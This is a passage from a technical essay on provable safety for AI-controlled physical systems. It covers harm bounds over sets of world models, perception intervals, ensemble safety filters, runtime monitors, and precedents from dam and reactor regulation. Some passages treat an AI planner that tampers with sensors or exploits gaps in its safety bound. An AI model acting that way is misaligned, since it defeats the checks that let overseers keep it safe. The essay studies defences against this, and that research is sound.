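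The remaining assumption to validate is that the true theory is on the list, with a prior at least as large as the one used to choose $\alpha$. Bengio and colleagues show how the bound can fail when the true theory is missing, using a fair coin and two candidate theories that are biased equally in opposite directions. Suppose one theory gives heads a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.4. Each toss then changes the odds between them by a factor of 1.5. An excess of 20 tails is not unusual after 400 tosses of a fair coin, and it puts the odds at $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300 to 1, in favour of the 0.4 theory. If heads means harm, a guardrail with $\alpha = 0.001$ discards the 0.6 theory and bounds the risk at 0.4, although the true risk is 0.5. More data doesn't fix this, because the odds keep shifting between strongly favouring one theory and strongly favouring the other.

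No candidate theory of a river or a city is exactly true. Bengio and colleagues say that finding bounds that need only partial theories is an open problem.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a *bandit*, a task in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. There are ten options, each with a known subset of ten possible features. Only some features count toward the reward, and the agent isn't told which. An option's average reward is the number of its features that count. The agent starts with $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ equally weighted theories of which features count, one of which is always correct. An episode ends after 25 choices, or earlier if a single reward exceeds a threshold, which makes the bandit explode. The threshold is about the average reward of the best option, so the options with the highest average rewards are also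 the most likely to cause an explosion.

Over 10,000 episodes per setting, the guardrail's behaviour depended heavily on $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ was near 0, it rejected almost every option, so there were few deaths and little reward, while near 1 it rejected few options and deaths were frequent. The extra risk increased reward up to a point, but at the loosest limit on risk, 0.1 per action, early deaths began to reduce reward. For intermediate values of $\alpha$, the guardrail performed much like one that averages the theories' harm probabilities, sometimes with more deaths *and* less reward. In this experiment, the cautious bound had no clear advantage over averaging except where it stopped the agent from doing much.

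Safety also depends on the limit on risk per action. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many deaths at a limit of 0.1, because 25 actions that each carry a risk of 0.1 cause an explosion with probability $1 - 0.9^{25} \approx 0.93$.

With 1,024 equally weighted theories, the guarantee is vacuous once $\alpha$ reaches about 0.001. For larger values, the estimate was still at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theory guaranteed, but the overestimates came from less dangerous actions. When Bengio and colleagues looked only at actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, guardrails with a large $\alpha$ usually underestimated the risk.

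Keeping a set of theories helps when data cannot distinguish between them. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the sensors *record* harm. While the sensors work, the two make identical predictions, so no observation favours either. With a small enough $\alpha$, both stay in the set. If tampering with the sensors counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

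*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes building on *safe policy improvement*, which accepts a new policy only if it improves on the old one under every model consistent with the data. Like the infra-Bayesian agents in the first section, this approach evaluates actions against a whole set of models. Delgrange notes that existing methods need extensive data and do not scale to general state spaces.

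The harm bound is also hard to scale. A computer can exactly update the probabilities of 1,024 theories, but not of all the possible theories of a city. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the posterior, and they ask how to stop the agent from learning to exploit the network's errors. If the posterior is only an estimate, the theorem no longer guarantees protection against a searching planner.

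### Transition probabilities with margins

Another approach keeps one model but replaces its probabilities with ranges. A *Markov decision process* lists a system's possible states and gives the probability of each next state, based only on the current state and action. An *interval* Markov decision process gives each probability a lower and an upper limit. The distributions within these limits form a credal set, and the verifier searches for the lowest probability of staying safe that any of them allows.

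Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) apply this to a car's automatic emergency brake in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*. The car's motion and its brake controller follow known rules, so standard methods can produce a nondeterministic model that contains their behaviour. The neural network that detects obstacles has no such rules, so they learn probability ranges for the detector alone, from images labelled with the car's true situation, and combine the two models. They prove that, with high probability over the data, the combined model's lowest probability of safety is no higher than the real system's.

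A small example shows how more data raises the safety probability that a verifier can prove. Suppose the car hits an obstacle only if the detector misses it in three consecutive frames. The true miss rate is 10% in every frame, so the true chance of a collision is $0.1^3 = 0.001$. The engineers test the detector on $n$ independent images and observe a miss rate of exactly 10%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray, lets them conclude with 95% confidence that

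$$\text{true miss rate} \;\le\; 0.1 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}.$$

| Test images | Upper limit on the miss rate | Provable chance of no collision |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22.2% | 98.90% |
| 1,000 | 13.9% | 99.73% |
| 10,000 | 11.2% | 99.86% |
| No limit | 10% | 99.90% |

The car is equally safe in every row.

Cleaveland and colleagues point out that the model needs more than a margin for limited data. It has a finite number of states, so it must group distances into bands, while the detector's performance changes continuously with distance. Suppose the 10% is an average over a band in which the miss rate is 2% at the near end and 25% at the far end. If all three frames come from near the far end, the chance of missing all three is about $0.25^3 \approx 0.016$. A sound model of this band therefore cannot guarantee more than a 98.4% chance of at least one detection, however many images the engineers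 collect. Narrower bands would help, but each would contain fewer images.

To set this second margin, the team fits a logistic curve to estimate how detection varies within a band, then widens the range accordingly. Earlier methods accounted for limited data alone or for neither source of error. Cleaveland and colleagues tested their method in the CARLA driving simulator with a synthetic detector and with YOLO11, a neural object detector. Their models were conservative in these tests, unlike those from simpler methods.

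Several assumptions remain. The test images must resemble what the car will meet on the road, and a simulator cannot establish that. The fitted curve must describe the detector well enough. The modeller also has to decide which transitions are impossible, because data cannot show that a transition never happens and the verification algorithms require a lower limit above zero for any transition that the model allows.

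The assumption that the current state contains everything relevant may be the hardest to meet. Suppose fog makes the detector miss every frame on one drive in ten, and it misses none on the other nine. The average miss rate is still 10%, so the learned range looks correct. But the chance of three misses in a row is now 10%, a hundred times the 0.1% in the example. Adding fog to the state would solve the problem, but only if the model's designers recognize that fog matters.

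### Treating unfamiliar predictions as unsafe

Robots that work from camera images often use a *latent* world model, which compresses each image into a short list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change with the robot's actions. A *safety filter* built on such a model estimates how close the robot will come to failure even if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If the robot's main controller proposes an action that would bring it too close to failure, the filter substitutes a safer one.

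The filter is only as reliable as the model's predictions. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a simulated car whose training data included no examples of it entering one of two forbidden regions. The model predicted that if the car drove into that region, it would jump to a safe place.

The remedy is an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks that learn the same prediction task from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to be similar in situations like those in the training data and to differ elsewhere. The method measures this disagreement by subtracting the average uncertainty of the individual networks from the uncertainty of the pooled prediction, which removes the random variation that all of them predict. If the disagreement passes a threshold, the filter treats the predicted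 step as a failure, just like a collision, so the model in effect allows for the worst outcome wherever it lacks relevant training data.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal calibration on held-out runs. This guarantees that in most new runs from the same source, only a small share of steps will exceed the threshold, which limits false alarms on familiar data. It does not limit how many dangerous steps stay below the threshold, so the guarantee covers tightness but not the containment that a safety proof needs.

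The filter correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones for a simulated car trained on 1,000 safe runs that never entered the forbidden region. When the team raised the calibrated threshold by 0.3, the filter recognised only 43% of unsafe states. A version that measured familiarity from the predicted state alone, without the action, recognised 56%. Tian and colleagues also found, when they examined failed plans, that a false prediction can look ordinary.

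In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without the top one falling off. The team trained the world model on 3,000 runs and tested each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Trained on successful runs only | 71% | 28% | 1% |
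| Known failures plus disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Known failures plus total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

Adding disagreement cut failures by a third compared with the filter that accounted only for recorded kinds of failure, but it raised interventions from 7% of cases to 38%. The version based on total uncertainty had slightly fewer failures but left more than a quarter of runs unfinished, because it also treated ordinary randomness as a warning. Two methods that trained the filter to be generally pessimistic, without measuring uncertainty, had failure rates of 33% and 41%, so pessimism seems to help only when it is applied in the right situations.

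The team then used a real robot arm to play Jenga, in which a player removes blocks from a tower without toppling it. The training data contained 720 runs, 90 of them failures. When the team replayed 50 sequences of actions that had brought the tower down, the new filter led to fewer failures than the one that accounted only for recorded failures.

These are useful improvements, but a filter that fails in one run out of five fails too often to guarantee safety. Seo and colleagues say that theirs offers no such guarantee. It requires the robot to start in a familiar, safe state and meet no unknown disturbances, and it is based on expected outcomes rather than the worst ones. Most importantly, it relies on the networks disagreeing wherever their predictions are dangerously wrong.

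### When every model has the same blind spot

Networks that learn from the same recordings can make the same mistake. In Seo and colleagues' design, every member of the ensemble also learns from images compressed by a single world model. If the compression discards a film of oil on a block, no member can take it into account, and all of them may confidently predict a firm grip, with little measured disagreement. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the ensemble may not capture the world model's true uncertainty.

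Enlarging an ensemble doesn't help if its networks all overlook the same hazards. Suppose each of five networks overlooks 10% of hazards. If they do so independently, all five will miss the same hazard once in 100,000 cases. If they all overlook the same 10%, they will all miss one hazard in ten, and adding a hundred more networks with the same gap wouldn't change that. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, separately written programs also failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

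A Bayesian posterior has the same weakness. If every theory of the reservoir leaves out seepage through the dam, the most cautious theory leaves it out too. The learner may even become very confident, as in the fair coin example, because posterior weights only compare the theories with one another.

Disagreement within an ensemble can reveal situations missing from the training data. The simulated car's forbidden region was absent from all 1,000 training runs, yet the filter still recognised nearly all the unsafe states. This is a good reason to prefer an ensemble to a single overconfident forecast. It is not evidence of containment, because the experimenters knew where the gap in the data was and could check it, while the gaps that matter most for a safety proof are unknown.

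A stronger reply is to make the members differ in more than their random starting points. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), recommends layers of protection that rely on partly independent observations, models and authority to intervene. A filter that uses the same faulty camera feed as the planner can repeat the planner's mistake. For the reservoir, one member could be a neural network trained on river gauges and another a simple physical calculation from rainfall and the shape of the valley. If the guardrail uses the highest estimate of risk, only one member has to detect the hazard, whereas averaging the estimates could hide that member's high estimate.

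Posterior weights can undo this benefit, though, because they favor models that predict accurately. Suppose the physical model gives each day's observed inflow half the probability that the neural network gives it. After 20 days, its weight relative to the network has fallen by a factor of about a million, and the guardrail will probably discard it. Yet it may be the only model that allows for a flood larger than any on record. Bengio and colleagues' theorem rules out this loss of weight for the *true* theory, but not for a crude theory that happens to be right about floods. Developers who want a bound from such a model have to exclude it from the posterior weighting and validate it separately.

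Building two models differently does not prove that they are independent either, because both may rely on the assumption that the upstream dam will stand. Butler and Finelli's objection to assuming independence applies here too.

### From model error to safe operation

Even a well-supported bound on a model's errors affects safety only through a planner, a controller and a physical machine. In a survey that draws on 163 works, Wang and colleagues separate the evidence into four levels. Model-level evidence concerns predictions and their stated uncertainty, planning-level evidence concerns the choices a planner makes with them, and behaviour-level evidence concerns what happens when a machine carries out those choices. Operational evidence covers longer use, including monitoring, recovery and software updates. Good results at one level do not guarantee good results at the next.

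The survey describes an experiment in which researchers altered the last layer of a learned model for balancing a pole on a moving cart. They searched for changes that would make control worse without making the model's predictions on test data any less accurate. They found changes that made the model useless for balancing the pole, and measuring its average accuracy did not reveal the problem.

Calibration has a similar limit. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) uses camera images to predict the probability that a vehicle will stay safe over a given number of future frames. The predictions are calibrated so that, for example, cases given a 0.9 probability of staying safe do so about 90% of the time. Over long periods, small prediction errors accumulate until the predicted images no longer resemble the ones that the safety classifier learned from, and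 its risk estimates become unreliable. Mao and colleagues reduce this problem by adapting the classifier as conditions change. But even perfect calibration would only make the estimates right on average. Wang and colleagues note that this doesn't establish calibration for the plans that a planner selects, which tend to be the ones that the model rates highest.

Little direct evidence covers all the levels. No single evaluation resource in the survey measures the validity of the model's internal state, its ranking of alternative plans, physical harm, timely intervention and recovery from faulty updates together under one definition of a hazard. The survey is not exhaustive, but its search ran to September 2026. Many of the studies it covers show a model or planner failing, but fewer trace the consequences of that failure.

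Wang and colleagues propose a test that would fill part of this gap. Evaluators take one starting state and a fixed set of plans, then assess each plan both in the learned model and in an independent simulator or controlled testbed. They count the plans that the model wrongly accepts as safe separately from those it wrongly rejects. For an envelope, a wrongly accepted plan is evidence that the envelope doesn't contain everything that can happen, and a wrongly rejected plan shows that it is loose enough to rule out a safe plan. The results cover only the plans in the set.

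An agent that keeps learning will also find plans outside any set chosen in advance. Delgrange gives the example of a delivery robot trained mainly in a warehouse's central corridor. The robot finds a rarely used shortcut that its world model predicts is safe, but its training data included none of the forklifts that drive there. Current estimates of a model's error often assume that the data distribution stays fixed or that the agent has explored every state. Delgrange therefore proposes updating these estimates as the robot works and marking the shortcut as uncertified until there is enough data about it.

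## Can the bounds be checked while the system runs?

Delgrange's delivery robot found its unsafe shortcut only after it had started work. Operation provides evidence that laboratory tests cannot, because it samples the conditions that actually occur and the actions the AI chooses. If a planner picks a plan that exploits a gap in the envelope, engineers can measure the outcome and compare it with the model. They only have to show that the envelope contains what just happened, whereas validation before release requires showing that it contains everything that could happen.

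### From a proof to a running check

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to derive such a check from the same model that the safety proof uses. Its main example is a water tank, so the method is easy to apply to the reservoir.

The method starts with a nondeterministic model of one control cycle. In the reservoir's daily cycle, the controller picks a release $r$ from 0 to 15, the inflow $w$ can be anything from 0 to 25, and the level changes from $x$ to $x + w - r$. A theorem prover then shows that every sequence of these cycles stays safe, provided the controller follows certain rules. The proof relies on an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start, remains true after every cycle the model permits, and implies safety. If the controller keeps its gates fully open, a suitable invariant is that the level is at most $100 - 10k$ when $k$ days of the guarantee are left.

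The next step is to derive the *monitor*, a test that the computer applies to each new measurement. It has to establish that the model could have produced the latest change. If $x$ was yesterday's level and $x^+$ is today's, some permitted inflow must connect them:

$$\exists\, w \in [0, 25]: \quad x^+ = x + w - r.$$

The theorem prover eliminates the unknown $w$ in advance, which leaves simple arithmetic on measured quantities:

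$$0 \le x^+ - x + r \le 25.$$

ModelPlex does the same for models with differential equations. Its theorem prover tries to prove that some run of the model leads from the old measurements to the new ones, which is not true in general. The prover simplifies this statement as far as it can, and the conditions it cannot prove become the monitor. If the measurements satisfy those conditions, the proof is complete for that step. The computer can check the conditions in every control cycle because the work grows only in proportion to their length.

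Suppose the starting state met the proof's assumptions and every measured step has passed. The whole history is then a run of the model, and the proof covers all such runs, so the current state is safe. This is the transfer argument applied to what the system has done instead of everything it could do. The argument covers the next state only if the next step also passes.

Mitsch and Platzer reject raising an alarm only when the level goes above 100 or the invariant fails, because either would be too late. At 101 the reservoir has already overflowed, and once the invariant fails, the proof no longer shows that the controller's actions are safe. A rise from 40 to 52 with the gates fully open is harmless in itself, but it implies an inflow of 27, so the monitor detects that the envelope is wrong while the reservoir still has plenty of room.

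### What holds when a check fails

If a check fails, the remaining guarantee depends on whether a command or the physical world didn't fit the model. A *controller monitor* tests each command before it takes effect. If the verified model doesn't allow the command, the system discards it and uses a *fallback*, an action that the proof already covers. The safety guarantee still holds because the rejected command never takes effect.

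A *model monitor* checks the physical result, as the inflow formula does, so it can detect a deviation from the model only after it has happened. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) proves that a fallback would preserve safety if it took over at the start of the deviating step, but the deviation is measured only at the end of that step. Once the check fails, the proof alone therefore doesn't guarantee that the current state is safe or that the fallback will keep the system safe.

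ModelPlex adds a *prediction monitor* for cases where the physics deviates from the model. Before a command takes effect, this monitor tests whether the invariant would still hold throughout the next cycle if the deviation stayed within a stated bound. If the test passes and the deviation stays within that bound, the system is still safe when the model check fails, and the fallback starts from a state that satisfies the invariant. Without such a bound, Mitsch and Platzer offer only best-effort mitigation.

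Their simulation of the water tank includes both kinds of failure. The tank's maximum level is 1, and the controller acts every two seconds. At four seconds, the controller chose an unsafe flow, so the controller monitor rejected it and the fallback drained some water. Between 12 and 14 seconds, an unexpected disturbance raised the level by an extra 0.05 per second. The command was acceptable, so a check on commands alone would have missed the problem. The model monitor detected it at 14 seconds, when the level was already 0.1 higher than it should have been. The fallback still kept the tank from overflowing because the disturbance was small.

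Since the 1990s, engineers have used a design called Simplex, in which trusted fallbacks supervise untrusted controllers. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that ModelPlex adds proofs that the monitors are correct and checks the whole model, not only the commands.

### An inflow of 28

Suppose the reservoir stands at 70 in the morning. With the gates fully open, the envelope of 0 to 25 guarantees three days without overflow, because the level on successive mornings can be at most 80, 90 and 100. The river then delivers 28 and the gates release 15, so the level is 83 the next morning. The monitor calculates the inflow as $83 - 70 + 15 = 28$, which is more than 25, and raises an alarm.

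The three-day guarantee no longer holds, because the invariant required a level of at most 80 with two days left. Even if the inflow returns to its old range, the worst-case level is 93 after one day and 103 after two, so the old envelope would support a proof for only one more day. The engineers also have less reason to trust that envelope, since the river has just exceeded it.

The weaker claim is that the chance of an inflow above 25 is at most 0.001 on any day. One such inflow doesn't refute it, and the claim still supports at least a 99.9% chance of avoiding an overflow the next day. It gives no useful bound for the day after that, because two days of inflow at 25 would cause an overflow.

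There is still time for a fallback. Suppose the dam has an emergency spillway that takes a day to open and then releases up to 25 a day on top of the gates' 15. If the river delivers 28 again while the spillway is opening, the level rises to 96, and a third day at 28 with both outlets open would lower it to 84. The reservoir can take up to 32 on the day the spillway is opening and up to 40 a day after that.

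But these limits protect the reservoir only if the inflow stays within them, so the fallback needs its own valid envelope. A fallback proof based on the range of 0 to 25 would have stopped applying at the same moment as the controller's proof. Suppose the engineers can justify a wider range of 0 to 40. The inflow could then be 40 for one day before the alarm and for another while the spillway opens, raising the level by 25 each day. To be sure the reservoir can hold both increases, the level has to start at 50 or below.

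The prediction monitor would enforce this kind of margin, which would mean storing 20 fewer units of water than starting at 70. The engineers could then use the narrower envelope for everyday planning without relying on it to prevent a disaster. Without the margin, the alarm may be useless because the first violation of the envelope already causes a flood. From a level of 70, a single day above 45 causes an overflow even with the gates fully open.

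### How often the checks fail

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, tested verified monitors on a simulated car. Their model assumed idealised motion along straight lines and arcs, with a one-metre tolerance for imperfect steering and simplified physics. Automatic controllers and human drivers drove the car around three courses. Depending on the course and driver, the controller check failed 0.1% to 4.7% of the time, and the physics check failed 4% to 66% of the time.

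There were no safety violations, but this is weak evidence for the proof on the course where the physics check usually failed, because the car then braked without the strong guarantee that applied at other times. Careful driving made the check fail less often. On a course with tight turns, raising the average speed of one type of controller from 3.95 to 4.69 metres per second increased failures of the physics check from 4% to 11%.

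A later project had to weaken its monitor because of this mismatch. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes a *shield* that blocks a neural network's unsafe commands, but only while the observed behaviour matches the model. In early experiments, the simulated car departed from the model so often that the full model check would have switched off the shield in most states. The team kept the shield on by checking only whether the car's state satisfied the invariant. This gave up the early warning that the full check provides, and Mitsch and Platzer had rejected the same test because it reacts too late.

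Both projects measured the gap between a simple model and a more detailed simulator, so the figures may differ for real cars. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) ran verified monitors on robot hardware and extended the proofs to the executable code, so most of the remaining doubt is about the physical environment. Mitsch and Platzer recommend revising the model if the physics check fails often.

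### What guaranteed-safe AI asks of monitoring

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the assumptions in a world model may hold only part of the time, so they want people to be able to audit the relevant parts of the model or monitor them at run time. Ammann includes run-time monitoring among the tools the ARIA programme wants to develop, as an additional layer of defence. The software would compare incoming observations with the mathematical model and alert people to anomalies that might affect safety.

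For automated physical systems, Ammann describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for their combined behaviour. Certifying them together matters because the main controller can make the backup useless. For example, a main controller rewarded for keeping a reservoir fuller will tend to use up the margin that the spillway needs. The verifier should therefore approve a plan only if the backup would still work at every step.

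Another safeguard is to limit the *deployment period*, the time the system may run before someone renews its certificate. Under Dalrymple and colleagues' rule for model errors, a guarantee weakens with every step it covers. With a four-day proof, the reservoir controller may run for four days. Before the four days end, it needs a new proof that starts from the current water level, or the fallback has to take over.

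Shorter periods alone do not reduce the total risk. If the chance of a model error is 1 in 10,000 at each step, a hundred periods of 100 steps carry the same total risk as one period of 10,000 steps. The limit helps if engineers use the breaks to find slow changes, for example by measuring silt, recalibrating the gauge and updating the inflow range. It also helps if stopping the AI leaves the system in a safe state. However, a river keeps flowing after the reservoir controller stops, so ending the controller's deployment is itself a fallback that needs a proof.

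### What a monitor can miss

Monitoring is most useful when danger builds up through a series of measurable states. It can't prevent harms that are complete as soon as they begin. If an AI system publishes instructions for making a toxin, for example, an alarm afterwards comes too late. The system has to block such an action in advance, so it must rely on the model's predictions.

Measurement errors can also hide a gradual departure from the model. A monitor has to accept a reading if some true value within the sensor's margin of error would fit the model. If it compares only successive readings, a slow drift can pass each test. In an example from Mitsch and Platzer's 2018 paper, a monitor checks that another aircraft keeps a constant speed. The speed starts to drift, but the monitor accepts two more readings before it detects the change.

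In the reservoir example, a check on the total inflow over several days can catch a violation that daily checks miss. Suppose the gauge can be wrong by 1 in either direction, so the difference between two readings can be wrong by 2. A daily check must then allow a measured inflow of up to 27. If the river delivers 26 every day and the gauge reads correctly, the daily check never fails. A check on the total over $n$ days must allow only $25n + 2$. By the third day the total is 78 and the limit is 77, so the monitor raises an alarm. Mitsch and Platzer use a similar running estimate, which requires that the sensor's error never exceeds its stated limit.

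A longer history doesn't help if the model leaves out the relevant variable, such as seepage through the dam. If 3 units a day seep away, the monitor calculates an inflow of 17 when the true inflow is 20, so the leak looks like slightly drier weather. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, warns that monitors cannot directly check every verified property at run time. It says designers should specify what a monitor can observe, how much history it must keep, how it represents uncertainty, and when it can reliably detect a violation.

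Limits on probability take the longest to check, because the betting sceptic must wait for several rare events. If the true chance of an inflow above 25 were 0.005 a day, five times the assumed limit, the wait would be about two years at the average growth rate. Engineers can respond sooner by treating every inflow above 25 as an alarm, even though the model allows such inflows. If the limit of 0.001 is correct, these alarms will trigger the fallback at most once every 1,000 days on average.

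## What happened in fields that already rely on bounding models?

For more than 75 years, American engineers have designed dams to withstand an estimated upper limit on rainfall. Nuclear regulators and banks have also used bounding models for decades. In all three fields, experience with the bounds led experts or regulators to rethink them.

### The most rain that can fall

*Probable maximum precipitation* is meant to be the greatest depth of rain physically possible for a given place, area, duration and season. The US National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) reports that the United States has more than 16,000 high-hazard dams, which are dams whose failure would probably kill people. Like the reservoir's inflow range of 0 to 25, the estimate defines a set of possible outcomes, and a single storm that exceeds it refutes it.

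To make an estimate, engineers start from a catalogue of extreme storms. They decide where else each storm could have happened, increase its rainfall to allow for wetter air, and adjust for mountains. Suppose a storm dropped 300 mm of rain when the air above held 50 mm of water as vapour, and the most the air there has held is 65 mm. The engineers multiply the rainfall by 65/50 to get 390 mm. This assumes that rainfall rises in proportion to moisture. The National Academies found that neither simulations nor observations support that assumption, but they still consider the step a plausible safety factor.

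The estimates usually depend most on a judgement about where a storm could have happened. For much of the eastern United States, they depend heavily on a single storm that dropped 780 mm in four and a half hours at Smethport, Pennsylvania, in July 1942. The area of heaviest rain had no conventional gauges. Surveyors collected more than 400 readings from improvised containers there, and the record figure comes from a mason jar. Such surveys became less common when federal dam-building priorities changed, so the catalogue has gaps that nobody can list, and an unmeasured storm can't show that the bound is too low.

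Even so, measured storms have exceeded some of the estimates. The National Academies also found no compelling physical or statistical case that rainfall has an upper limit, and they recommend redefining probable maximum precipitation as a depth with an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded, for a stated climate period. We made the same change to the reservoir's envelope when we replaced "never above 25" with a probability of at most 0.001.

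The old bound was still useful because it led to dams that were mostly big enough, even though it could be wrong as a physical limit. The National Academies call it a successful engineering standard because few structures have failed in floods larger than they were designed for. A storm that exceeds the bound for its location may not fall upstream of a dam, and a dam may survive a larger flood than its designers assumed.

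The new definition requires someone to choose the probability. Rough assessments put the annual chance of exceeding current estimates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million. The National Academies calculate that if every high-hazard dam were built to the 1 in 10,000 level, about two a year would fail catastrophically, which the public would probably not accept. At 1 in 10 million, there would be about one failure every 600 years. The Academies want federal and state agencies to develop national guidance on which probability to use.

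Direct observation can't confirm either probability. Rainfall records cover only tens to hundreds of years, while a zero-failure test of even the 1 in 10,000 level would need about 30,000 years. Pooling the records of all 16,000 dams doesn't solve this, because a single storm can affect many of them.

The National Academies therefore want to estimate the probabilities from large numbers of climate simulations detailed enough to represent individual storms, which they expect to be possible within a decade. Engineers would then need evidence that the simulated storms behave like real ones, which finer detail alone doesn't ensure. Short, local storms are the hardest to simulate, and they matter most for dams that drain small areas. Half of the high-hazard dams drain less than 20 square kilometres. Because the climate is changing, no estimate stays valid indefinitely. The U.S. Code's *Improving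 probable maximum precipitation estimates* calls for a plan to update the national estimates within six years of the report and at least every ten years after that.

For world models, the case is a warning not to treat the worst events on record as the worst physically possible. A long record in which nothing exceeds the bound is also weaker evidence for an AI's world model than for a dam, because storms don't depend on the rainfall estimate, whereas an AI planner may seek out the actions for which its bound is wrong.

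### Deliberately pessimistic reactor calculations

The fuel in a nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the products of fission continue to decay. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes (a *loss-of-coolant accident*), an emergency system has to supply more water before the fuel overheats. US rules issued in January 1974 require plant owners to calculate how hot the *cladding*, the metal tubes around the fuel, would become in such an accident. The calculated temperature must not exceed 2200°F (1204°C).

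Such accidents were poorly understood in 1974, so Appendix K of the rules required pessimistic assumptions in the calculation. For example, the owners had to assume that a main pipe broke completely in two and add 20% to the standard estimate of the heat from decay.

Kessler and Fader (1977) compared the Appendix K method with a more realistic one for a reactor designed by their company, Combustion Engineering. They set the power at the hottest part of the fuel so that the Appendix K calculation gave a peak of about 2200°F. With more realistic assumptions at the same power, the peak was 980°F (544°C) lower, too cool for the cladding to oxidise or burst. They attached no confidence level to this result, and they relaxed several assumptions at once, including the break, the decay heat and the number of working safety systems. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference could safely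 be removed.

Experiments at a test reactor called LOFT provided more direct evidence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reported that cladding temperatures measured in LOFT's large-break tests stayed well below the licensing limit.

### Why the regulators allowed realism

In 1988 the NRC changed the rule to let plant owners use a realistic model if they estimated its uncertainty and showed a high probability of meeting the limits (Federal Register, 1988). The NRC considered the 95th percentile of the calculated results high enough. Owners could also keep using Appendix K.

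Cost was one reason for the change. The pessimistic calculation restricted how some plants could operate, and the NRC estimated that raising a plant's power by 5% would save $18 million to $127 million over time, depending on the plant. The NRC also argued that research had reduced the uncertainty the margins were meant to cover.

It also expected safety benefits. With more freedom in arranging the fuel, designers could reduce the number of neutrons hitting the reactor vessel wall, which lowers the risk that a sudden temperature change will crack it. The NRC's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), a guide to the new rule, adds that Appendix K had diverted staff from real safety questions to analyses based on assumptions known to be physically wrong.

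One commenter objected that the change was only about saving money and that large margins did no harm. The NRC replied that unnecessary margins use up resources that could improve safety elsewhere, though it admitted the benefit was hard to quantify. It also said large pipe breaks were so unlikely that the choice of method hardly affected public risk. This supports relaxing the rule, but it also means the old margins had not made this kind of accident much more dangerous.

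### How pessimism can mislead

Pessimistic assumptions can also give a false picture of an accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) warns in its current guide that they may change the order and timing of events or hide important ones. Two pessimistic assumptions can cancel each other out. An assumption may be pessimistic at the start of an accident and optimistic later, or pessimistic about one safety limit and optimistic about another.

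Suppose we test the reservoir's emergency plan against only the largest possible flood, arriving all at once. The operators notice immediately and open the spillway. A smaller flood that builds up over three days might be more dangerous, because the operators might wait too long to open the spillway and let the reservoir overflow. Testing only the largest flood would miss that sequence of events.

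This fault comes from relying on a single worst case. An envelope with containment avoids it because the envelope for the reservoir includes both floods, so the verifier has to consider the slow one too. A single pessimistic run can safely replace the envelope only if worse inputs always lead to worse outcomes, as they do in the simple overflow proof. For anything as complicated as a reactor, someone has to show that this condition holds.

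*Uncertainty Analysis Becoming Common Practice in Safety Assessment* (Glaeser, 2010) compares two analyses of a main pipe break in a German reactor. An uncertainty analysis produced a temperature limit for each moment of the accident, high enough to cover at least 95% of the calculated outcomes with 95% confidence. A single "conservative" calculation used a realistic computer code with pessimistic inputs, such as high reactor power and high decay heat. It gave a higher peak temperature than the uncertainty analysis, but its temperature was below the limit during part of the accident. The conservative calculation left out the uncertainty in the code's physical models. Several countries accepted this kind of calculation for licensing.

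Like the zero-failure test, the uncertainty analysis needs at least 59 runs for 95% coverage at 95% confidence. These are runs of a computer code, with inputs drawn from ranges that analysts have chosen, so they show how the code behaves across those ranges. The reactor may behave differently. Glaeser reports that the choice of ranges affects the result much more than the number of runs or the probabilities assigned within each range.

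### An optimistic formula in a pessimistic model

The Appendix K method includes the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation, a formula for how quickly the cladding loses heat to the coolant. It turned out to overestimate the cooling under some conditions, which is dangerous because it lowers the calculated temperature. The Federal Register explains that the NRC let plants with approved models keep using the formula because comparisons with realistic codes showed that those models were still very pessimistic overall. The permission ends if other changes to the model lower its calculated peak temperature by 50°F or more.

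This differs from the method of Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, which requires each part of a model to be valid before the parts are combined. The NRC relied on some pessimistic parts to make up for an optimistic one. That can work for a fixed list of accidents, where engineers can check the total, but nobody can then safely remove a margin without knowing which errors it covers.

The NRC also requires owners to report errors that make a model too pessimistic. Owners have 30 days to report errors or changes whose effects add up to more than 50°F, whether each effect raises or lowers the temperature. An error that adds 40°F and another that removes 40°F therefore count as 80°F. Some commenters wanted to report only errors in the dangerous direction. The NRC refused because a large error in either direction raises doubts about the whole model. One-sided validation would miss errors that make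 a model too cautious, which may be the first sign that its designers have misunderstood something.

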